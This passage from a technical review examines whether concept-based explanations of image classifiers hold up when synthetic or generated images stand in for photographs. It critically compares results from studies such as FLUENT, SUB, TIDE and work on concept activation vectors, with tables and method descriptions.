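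FLUENT also shows the user what the concepts in a rule look like. It divides the photograph into a grid, blacks out one patch at a time and highlights the patch whose removal lowers the concept's score the most. If the rule requires a concept to be absent, it finds a similar reference photograph that shows the concept and highlights a patch there. It always highlights a patch, even if the concept isn't in the picture. The result also depends on patch size. Mirhaji and colleagues did not measure how often the highlighted patch was the right one.

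Other limits concern the data:

- All bees in a group have the same concept labels, and nobody checked whether the pollen or the leg hair was visible in each test photograph.
- All 600 test photographs were also among the 8,125 used to measure the classifiers' errors.
- For 447 of the 600, the classifiers' training set appears to contain another view from the same observation. This may have made the classifiers look better than they would on new bees, and so harder for the rules to beat.
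- Each result comes from a single random seed.

Mirhaji and colleagues call the chosen rule an interpretation of the predictions in the experts' terms, and it is not meant to describe how the classifier reached its answer. With ResNet-152, the rule belonged to a different group from the classifier's answer for 27.2% of the bee photographs, so the user would have seen reasons for a class the classifier had not chosen.

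### Finer concepts in shapes, kitchens, animals and birds

In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) try to find detailed concepts in a model trained only on broad ones. They start with a concept embedding model, whose vector for "contains vegetables" may also encode whether the vegetables are onions or carrots. For each broad concept, they train a sparse autoencoder on the concept's vectors and treat each unit as a possible sub-concept. An image counts as an example of the sub-concept if it activates the unit. They then train a new, hierarchical model to learn both the broad concepts and their sub-concepts.

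Hill and colleagues checked the sub-concepts by withholding some known concepts from the original model and matching each one to the sub-concept that predicted it best. The table gives the average AUC for these matches, for the same architecture trained without the discovered labels, and for the broad concepts.

| Collection | Discovered sub-concepts | Without discovered labels | Broad concepts | Class accuracy |
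|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPES (simple rendered images) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 87% |
| PseudoKitchens (realistic rendered images) | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 65% |
| AwA2 (photographs of animals) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 98% |
| CUB (photographs of birds) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 74% |

The averages include only matches that had an AUC above 0.7 when Hill and colleagues paired the concepts. They therefore describe how well the successful matches worked and leave out any withheld concepts for which the method found no match.

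The method scored higher on the synthetic images of SHAPES than on the photographs of CUB, probably because the two collections differ in difficulty, since the gap is nearly as large without the discovered labels (0.07) as with them (0.08). A second version of the method, which groups the vectors into clusters and matches sub-concepts differently, halved the gap to 0.04, with scores of 0.94 on SHAPES and 0.90 on CUB.

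Results on the other two collections do not divide simply between synthetic images and photographs. The rendered kitchens were the hardest to classify, and even an ordinary network reached only 67%. The model has to recognise one of ten recipes from 29 possible ingredients, some of which may be hidden or outside the picture. The animal photographs were the easiest. AwA2 gives all images of the same animal class the same labels, so recognising the animal is enough to predict them.

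ImageNet has no concept labels, so Hill and colleagues asked 20 people whether photographs matched the automatically generated name of a sub-concept. They said yes in 54.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% for photographs picked at random from the whole collection. This comparison is too easy for a test of sub-concepts, because even if the method had found only the broad concept, its photographs would have matched the name more often than random ones. A fairer comparison would have used photographs that show the broad concept but not the sub-concept.

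### Which differences could explain the gaps

In every pair, other things changed along with the realism of the images:

| Synthetic images and photographs | Number of concepts | Concept labels | Combinations of concepts | Classifier or network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes and CUB | 6 and 112 | Exact; class-level | One correlated pair; many | ResNet-18; Inception-v3 |
| 3D shapes and traffic signs | 6 and 43 | Exact; class-level | One correlated pair; many, often inseparable | ResNet-18 for both |
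| Playing cards and x-rays | 52 (11 in one version) and 13 | Exact; extracted from reports | Random, by hand or fixed; as findings occur in patients | VGG-11; DenseNet-121 |
| Invented patterns and bees | 16 and 4 | Exact; one list per group | Varied within a class; fixed | Same backbones, but classifiers 39–100% and 63–100% accurate |
| SHAPES and CUB | Different concepts | Exact; from annotators | Set by a program; natural | Ordinary network 89% and 80% accurate |

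For the 3D shapes, correlation is clearly the cause of the errors, because Heidemann and colleagues changed only the correlation and the amount of data. The results for birds and traffic signs also suggest that correlation causes errors. On CUB, wrong labels and differences between species could account for part of the gap, and the small number of training photographs could make moderate correlations harmful. Having more concepts matters mainly because it creates more pairs that can be correlated.

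Fixing the combinations was enough to make a detector rely on the wrong part of the image, even though the same program drew the cards and their realism did not change. Fixed combinations cannot explain the lower concept accuracy on x-rays, because accuracy on the class-level cards was almost perfect. Wrong training labels and findings that are hard to see are more likely reasons, but the experiment cannot separate their effects. Even a perfect detector would lose accuracy if the reports differed from the radiologists' labels for the test images.

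For FLUENT, the strength of the classifiers explains why the large gains disappeared, since rules can improve a classifier that is right 39% of the time far more than one that is right 99% of the time. It does not explain why the rules made results worse on the bee photographs. Five backbones classified at least 96% of these photographs correctly but still lost between 1.5 and 13.8 points with the rules, whereas equally strong classifiers on the synthetic images lost almost nothing. Error rates measured on unsuitable images, rules of unequal length and concept labels that are not specific to each photograph could all have contributed. Rules of unequal length would cause the same trouble on synthetic images, but the other two problems are typical of photographs.

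An experiment with playing cards could change only the realism of the images. Someone could deal three cards at a time from a shuffled deck, photograph them on different tables and record which cards they were. The concepts, labels and combinations would be the same as for the rendered random cards, and the network and saliency method could also stay the same. Any fall in the share of relevance on the right card would then come from the use of photographs.

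## Experiments that train on one kind of image and test on another

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained new detectors for each kind of image. A stricter test is to take a concept vector or detector learned from one kind of image and apply it to the other.

### Concept vectors from generated pictures

Astolfi and colleagues compared CAVs from generated pictures and from photographs for 41 concepts, such as "honeycombed", "leather" and "guitarist". The 50 to 120 photographs of each concept came from a texture dataset, a materials dataset, ImageNet and search engines. They generated the pictures with Flux 1.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1, using one prompt for all textures, for a realistic close-up dominated by the concept, and another for all objects, for the object in its natural setting.

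Astolfi and colleagues ran the images through four classifiers trained on ImageNet and used Visual-TCAV to compute the vectors at the last two convolutional layers. The average cosine similarity between the vectors from generated and real images was 0.54 for both Flux and GPT-Image-1, and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion. They call this partial alignment.

Even that may be generous, because both vectors start from the same point, the mean of the negative images. Suppose the means of the generated, real and negative images were all equally far apart. They would form a triangle with equal sides, and the two vectors would meet at an angle of 60 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.5. More generally, if both vectors have length $d$ and the angle between them is $\theta$, the distance between the generated and the real mean is

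$$d\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$$

For cosines of 0.54 and 0.59, this gives $0.96d$ and $0.91d$. If the lengths are roughly equal, the classifiers' activations for generated pictures of a concept typically differ from those for photographs of it almost as much as either set differs from the activations for the negative images.

### The similarity between two sets of photographs

The fair standard for these figures is the similarity between two sets of photographs of the same concept. Astolfi and colleagues drew pairs of separate, equally large groups from the images of each concept and compared their vectors. The similarity rose with the size of the groups, and at every size it was higher for generated pictures than for photographs. They show this for the CAVs as curves and give average figures for a second comparison, which uses CLIP's encoding of the images:

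| Sets compared, using CLIP | Flux 1.1 | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated and real | 0.673 | 0.706 | 0.708 |
| Real and real | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| Generated and generated | 0.858 | 0.911 | 0.876 |

By this measure, the generated pictures come within 0.04 to 0.07 of the fair ceiling, which looks much better than 0.54 to 0.59 out of 1. But CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, so it may be insensitive to differences in style that affect the four classifiers. The CLIP figures suggest that the generated pictures mostly show the intended content, but they don't show that a user can replace photographs with generated pictures when explaining a particular classifier.

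The ceiling also depends on where the second set of photographs comes from, because two groups from the same collection share its typical lighting and framing. 0.54 looks high next to the similarity below 0.1 that Ramaswamy and colleagues found between two different collections, although they used other concepts and another network. Testing the same 41 concepts with a second photographic collection would show how much of the gap comes from using generated images.

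The last row of the table shows that generated pictures of a concept resemble each other more than photographs do. Astolfi and colleagues conclude that the generators capture too little of the variety in real concepts. The fixed prompts probably contribute to this, and asking for a striped shirt, a striped fish and a striped awning might produce more variety. Uniform pictures can also mislead a user who checks a vector by generating a second batch, because the new vector will be close to the old one even if both point in the wrong direction.

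### Importance scores and edited photographs

Astolfi and colleagues then tested whether the choice of images changes the explanation. They paired each concept with a class, such as "striped" with zebra, and computed its importance with Visual-TCAV's attribution score. On average, the scores from generated pictures and photographs differed by 0.039 to 0.043. These differences are less small relative to the scores, which are themselves low, as the per-concept results show. The last row of the table gives the average over all 41 concepts.

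| Concept and class | Photographs | Flux 1.1 | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steeple, church | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.082 | 0.067 |
| Honeycombed, honeycomb | 0.193 | 0.156 | 0.110 | 0.193 |
| Striped, zebra | 0.195 | 0.111 | 0.089 | 0.033 |
| Spotted, Dalmatian | 0.171 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.018 |
| Fin, tench | 0.055 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| All concepts | 0.071 | 0.043 | 0.032 | 0.039 |

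The typical difference is thus more than half the average score. Most of the errors from generated pictures understate the concept's importance. A user who defined "spotted" with pictures from any of the three generators would conclude that spots hardly matter for recognising a Dalmatian. This may be because Visual-TCAV scales its concept maps by the user's examples. If the generated examples show unusually bold spots, the spots on a real dog will seem weak in comparison.

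TCAV scores, which ignore the size of an effect, could change even more. For "woven" and the class overskirt, the average score was 0.05 with photographs and with Stable Diffusion, but 0.63 with Flux and 0.61 with GPT-Image-1. The low scores suggest that a woven texture counts against the class, while the higher ones suggest that it counts slightly in favour. The scores for Flux and GPT-Image-1 also varied widely between networks and layers.

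In a last test, the researchers used GPT-Image-1 to remove the concept from the class photographs, for example the grass around a golf ball. The importance score fell by an average of 0.031 with vectors from photographs and by 0.013 to 0.016 with vectors from generated pictures. Astolfi and colleagues see this as further evidence that the generated concepts differ in meaning. However, most of the difference arises because the scores from generated pictures were lower to begin with. Relative to the averages in the table, removing the concept reduced the score by about 44% with photographs and by 37% to 41% with generated pictures.

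They also checked whether the removal had worked. When the importance score fell more, the classifier's probability for the class tended to fall more too (a rank correlation of 0.66). This suggests that the edits removed something the classifiers relied on, but not that they removed only the concept. Removing "sphere" from a picture of a golf ball, for instance, almost inevitably changes the golf ball too. The edited pictures are also generated images, so redrawing them may have changed the scores. An edit that left the concept in place would have measured this effect.

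### Improving the pictures with a few photographs

A generator might produce more suitable pictures if it first learned from real examples. Astolfi and colleagues describe an earlier study of this kind, *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models* by Campi, Borrego and colleagues (2025). It compared vectors from unmodified generators with vectors from generators that were fine-tuned, or trained further, on a small set of photographs of the concept. The method lets users refine the generated pictures, but the vectors matched those from real images less closely for complex concepts such as three-dimensional objects, and some pictures contained visible artefacts.

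Fine-tuning reduces the advantage of generated pictures, because someone has to find photographs of every concept. Those photographs could also define a CAV directly, so fine-tuning is worthwhile only if it leads to a better CAV than the photographs alone would.

### Making a Blue Jay with a yellow crown

To test transfer in the opposite direction, from photographs to generated images, Bader and colleagues built SUB, a set of 38,400 bird pictures that each show one attribute unusual for the species. It covers 33 species and 32 new attributes in 768 combinations, with 50 pictures of each.

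Their generator, Flux, is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise, predicts at each step which part of the current image is noise, and subtracts some of it until a picture remains. Tied Diffusion Guidance, the method that keeps Flux from drawing an ordinary Blue Jay, generates two pictures at once:

1. Both pictures start from the same noise. The prompt for the first is "a photo of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown", and the prompt for the second, the guide, is "a photo of a bird with a yellow crown".
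2. At each step, the model predicts the noise in both pictures, and the method compares the two predictions number by number.
3. Where the predictions are most alike, the method replaces both with their average. Elsewhere, each picture keeps its own prediction.
4. The share of averaged numbers, $\eta$, falls from 1 to 0 during the process. At the end, the method discards the guide.

Suppose the predictions at four positions are (0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.9) for the Blue Jay and (0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.1) for the guide, and $\eta$ is 0.5. The predictions differ least at the first two positions, so in both pictures they become their averages, 0.3 and 0.55. The predictions at the other two positions stay the same.

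If $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture), the share between two limits is

$$\eta = \left(\frac{t - t_{\min}}{t_{\max} - t_{\min}}\right)^{k}$$

The share is 1 above $t_{\max}$ and 0 below $t_{\min}$. For colours, Bader and colleagues set $t_{\max}$ to 0.9, $t_{\min}$ to 0.2 and $k$ to 10. The two pictures are therefore identical until $t = 0.9$, when the Blue Jay is still the same blurred shape as a bird that normally has a yellow crown. The share then drops quickly, to 35% at $t = 0.83$ and 0.1% at $t = 0.55$, which leaves time for the species' markings to form. Shapes and patterns need a more specific guide, such as a Brown Thrasher for a spotted breast or a hummingbird for a needle-shaped bill.

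### Bird detectors on generated birds

Bader and colleagues tested CBMs that were trained on CUB photographs and had 112 concepts, including 17 of the new attributes. They varied the training method and used either class-level or instance-level labels. Some models were trained on yes-or-no labels and others on labels that reflect the annotators' certainty. The table gives the share of pictures in which each model predicted the inserted attribute, which should be high, and the share in which it predicted the replaced attribute, which should be low. The last column gives the accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs for the attributes used in SUB.

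| Model | Labels | Inserted attribute reported | Replaced attribute reported | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent | Class-level | 40.8% | 48.4% | 95.9% |
| CBM, joint | Class-level | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.1% |
| One network per concept | Class-level | 0.4% | 0.0% | 78.3% |
| Concept embedding model | Class-level | 45.7% | 12.8% | 77.9% |
| CBM, independent | Class-level, with certainty | 12.9% | 6.0% | 84.8% |
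| CBM, joint | Class-level, with certainty | 5.8% | 6.0% | 85.8% |
| CBM, independent | Instance-level | 32.8% | 26.4% | 81.6% |
| CBM, joint | Instance-level | 27.1% | 32.9% | 83.4% |
| CBM, independent | Instance-level, with certainty | 11.2% | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| CBM, joint | Instance-level, with certainty | 6.1% | 7.6% | 74.9% |
| People | – | 94.0% | 3.2% | – |

Bader and colleagues emphasise that every model detected the inserted attribute less often than a coin flip would. A coin flip is a poor baseline because most attributes are absent from most birds, so a detector that ignored the image would rarely answer "present". The model with one network per concept seems to have behaved like such a detector. It almost never reported an attribute on the generated birds, but 78.3% of its labels on CUB were correct.

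Comparing predictions for the inserted and replaced attributes is more informative, because a general bias against predicting "present" affects both. The two most accurate models on CUB predicted the replaced attribute more often than the inserted one. They evidently relied on the rest of the bird, as expected after training with class-level labels. The concept embedding model predicted the inserted attribute more than three times as often as the replaced one, so it did respond to the change, but it still missed the inserted attribute in more than half of the pictures. Instance-level labels made the independent CBM less likely to predict the replaced attribute but no more likely to predict the inserted one.

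Bader and colleagues attribute the failures to the new combinations of attributes, but they did not test any CBM on generated birds with unchanged attributes, which would have isolated the effect of using generated images. The closest they came was when choosing species. They generated 20 ordinary pictures of every CUB species and kept the 33 species for which a classifier trained on CUB recognised all 20. This shows that a network trained on CUB can recognise some generated birds, but that network was not a CBM, and the pictures were made with ordinary prompting.

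As indirect evidence, the independent CBM reported the replaced attributes in 48.4% of the pictures, so its detectors did not simply stop working on generated images. But nobody knows how often it would have reported the same attributes on generated birds that really had them. If it did so 95% of the time, the new combinations would explain most of the failures, whereas at 50% the use of generated images would explain many of them. Tied Diffusion Guidance could produce the pictures needed to measure this rate, for example a Blue Jay with a blue crown, generated using a guide that also has one.

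The attributes that were meant to stay the same on each bird could serve as a control without any new pictures, but they are unreliable because the generator sometimes changed them too. For example, if a Blue Jay loses its crest along with its blue crown, the picture can't be used to test whether a CBM can detect crests. When people inspected a sample, they recognised the intended species in more than half of the pictures for 27 of the 33 species, and in more than 90% for only ten.

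Class-level labels cannot be the only problem, because CLIP and five similar models, which were trained without CUB's concept labels, also had difficulty. Each model had to choose one attribute from a group, such as the possible crown colours, or "none". The models chose the inserted attribute in 39.2% to 46.8% of the pictures, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people. They chose the replaced attribute in 18.3% to 26.9%, two to three times as often as guessing would.

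### Between rendered objects and photographs

SUB tests detectors on images unlike any they were trained on. *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2024) studies an easier situation, in which a network trains on many images of one kind and a few of the other. It uses the VisDA-2017 collection, which contains both rendered 3D models and photographs of 12 classes of object, such as aeroplanes, cars and trains.

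The network learns its own unnamed concepts, one for every class. One part computes the concept values, from which a decoder must be able to rebuild the image. Another part computes how relevant each concept is to the image, and the class scores depend mainly on the products of value and relevance. Three additions to the training loss are meant to keep the concepts consistent:

- *Contrastive learning* makes altered copies of an image, for instance cropped or recoloured ones, and rewards similar concept values for copies of the same image and different values for copies of different images. This should teach the network to ignore superficial differences between renderings and photographs.
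- *Prototype grounding* pulls the concept values of every image towards a reference for its class.
- *Fidelity regularisation* rewards similar concept values for images of the same class and kind.

The reference for class $c$ is a weighted average,

$$C_c = \mu\,\bar F_c^{\,\text{many}} + (1-\mu)\,\bar F_c^{\,\text{few}}$$

where the two terms are the mean concept values of five images of the plentiful kind and of one image of the scarce kind. Since rendered and photographed cars share one reference, their concept values should become more alike.

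Sinha and colleagues measured the consistency between two images of the same class as the number of concepts active in both divided by the number active in at least one. A score of 1 means the images always share the same concepts. In the table, the arrows point from the plentiful kind of image to the scarce kind, which was used for testing.

| Model | Accuracy, photographs → rendered | Accuracy, rendered → photographs | Consistency, rendered | Consistency, photographs |
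|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 79.8% | 49.4% | – | – |
| BotCL | 80.2% | 49.8% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| New network, basic version | 79.6% | 49.2% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| With grounding | 81.3% | 49.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| With grounding and contrastive learning | 82.4% | 53.4% | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Every model did about 30 percentage points worse when trained on rendered objects and tested on photographs than the other way around. Using rendered images to avoid labelling photographs depends on the harder direction. The models struggled with it even though their backbone had the advantage of pretraining on ImageNet photographs.

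Greater consistency did not lead to much better transfer. Grounding raised consistency on photographs from 0.74 to 0.81 but accuracy only from 49.2% to 49.5%. Contrastive learning then raised accuracy by 3.9 points without changing consistency. BotCL, the model from the experiments on rendered shapes, had the most consistent concepts on photographs but was less accurate than the full version of the new network.

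The score also doesn't show whether concepts keep their meaning between photographs and renderings, because it compares photographs only with photographs and renderings only with renderings. A concept could stand for wings in photographs and wheels in renderings and still get a perfect score. A network with as many concepts as classes could also score 1 by using one concept for each class, which would explain nothing. As evidence that concepts keep their meaning, Sinha and colleagues show the images that most strongly activate a few concepts. One concept picks out objects with wings in both photographs and renderings, but these are all aeroplanes, so it might stand for the class rather than for wings.

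They come closer to measuring agreement between kinds of image on another collection, which shows everyday objects in photographs, clip art and other styles. Photographs were the plentiful kind and clip art the scarce one. Without grounding, the average distance between the concept values of the clip art and the class references was 0.93, and the network's accuracy was 58.3%. The usual amount of grounding reduced the distance to 0.18 and raised accuracy to 60.2%. Ten times as much grounding made the concept values match the references almost exactly, at a distance of 0.01, but lowered accuracy to 55.1%.

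### Concept maps from one generated picture

Transferring the labels is another option. A generated picture can show where a concept is, and a model can then learn from real images with the concept marked in the corresponding place. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *TIDE*, do this in four steps:

1. The language model GPT-3.5 lists stable local features of each class, such as the whiskers, ears and eyes of a cat.
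2. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates one picture per class from a prompt that contains these words. Inside the generator, cross-attention links each word to positions in the picture, which gives a map for "whiskers".
3. The generator also computes features for real images. The method compares these with the features of the generated picture and marks the best-matching places, so the whiskers of one generated cat indicate where the whiskers are in thousands of other images.
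4. An ordinary classifier learns the classes, and the method keeps only the concepts whose maps overlap well with this classifier's saliency maps.

A new network then learns to predict classes and concepts. One loss trains the network's saliency map for each concept to match the transferred map. A second loss is lower when the features inside the mapped regions are similar for the same concept in an image and its altered copy, and different for different concepts.

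Agarwal and colleagues trained on one kind of image and tested on three others. In PACS, for instance, the kinds are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and in VLCS they are four collections of photographs. The table gives the average accuracy over all choices of which kind to train on.

| Collection | Ordinary training | Best earlier method | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 49.4% | 71.9% | 80.0% |
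| VLCS | 59.1% | 63.7% | 77.1% |
| Office-Home | 54.0% | 57.9% | 74.0% |
| DomainNet | 68.2% | 73.3% | 82.1% |

These are large gains, but it is unclear how much they depend on accurate maps. On PACS, training with class and concept labels gave 49.7%, and adding the loss that matches the saliency maps raised this only to 49.9%. The comparison of features raised it to 73.7%. This second loss also uses the maps to select regions, but comparing whole images or random regions might have helped as well. Agarwal and colleagues show examples of transferred maps but don't score them against outlines drawn by people. This test would be possible with PASCAL-Part, which has such outlines for animal and vehicle parts.

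The remaining gain on PACS, from 73.7% to 80.0%, came from a correction step that uses the concepts directly. During training, the method stores the average features of each concept as its signature. If the network classifies a sketch as a guitar, for example, the method compares the features it used for "strings" with the signature for strings. If they differ too much, the method covers the region that led to the prediction and runs the network again, up to ten times.

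For a network trained on photographs and tested on sketches, checking the predictions and correcting the rejected ones raised accuracy from 74.8% to 82.3%. The check accepted 72.2% of the predictions, and 93.8% of these were right. Therefore, only about 25% of the rejected predictions were right before correction, and 52.5% were right afterward. The signatures learned from photographs could thus distinguish good predictions from bad ones on sketches. This is better evidence that the concepts transfer than the overall accuracy is, although it shows that they are useful for classification, not that "strings" is the correct name.

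### Textures, objects and parts

Only Astolfi and colleagues give results for individual concepts, and these do not show an advantage for textures or objects. Averaged over the three generators, the similarity between generated and real vectors was 0.55 for the 25 textures and 0.56 for the 16 objects. Both groups contain very good and very poor matches:

| Concept | Type | Flux 1.1 | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
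|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waffled | Texture | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Chequered | Texture | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Plastic | Texture | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Guitarist | Object | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Cloister | Object | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Cast iron | Object | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Steeple | Object | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Fin | Object | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The choice of image generator can matter as much as the concept. GPT-Image-1 matched "cloister" poorly and Flux matched "chequered" poorly, while the other two generators did much better in each case. Someone who tested only one generator could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a concept.

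Similarity also varied with the source of the photographs, averaging 0.64 for objects from ImageNet and 0.42 for those from search engines. The classifiers were trained on ImageNet, which may have helped with the first group, but the groups also contain different objects. The concept types are debatable too, since Astolfi and colleagues count cast iron as an object and metal as a texture. Campi and colleagues' poor results with three-dimensional objects may therefore be due to their generators or their choice of concepts.

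There is too little evidence to draw any conclusion about parts. "Steeple" and "fin" are the only clear examples among the 41 concepts, and their averages, 0.78 and 0.25, are close to opposite ends of the range. The prompt for "fin" did not specify an animal, so the generators may have drawn fins unlike those in the photographs. SUB has many attributes of crowns, bills and wings, but the CBM results are averages over all of them. A user who wants to explain a bird classifier with generated images of a "hooked beak" would have to test that concept against photographs first.
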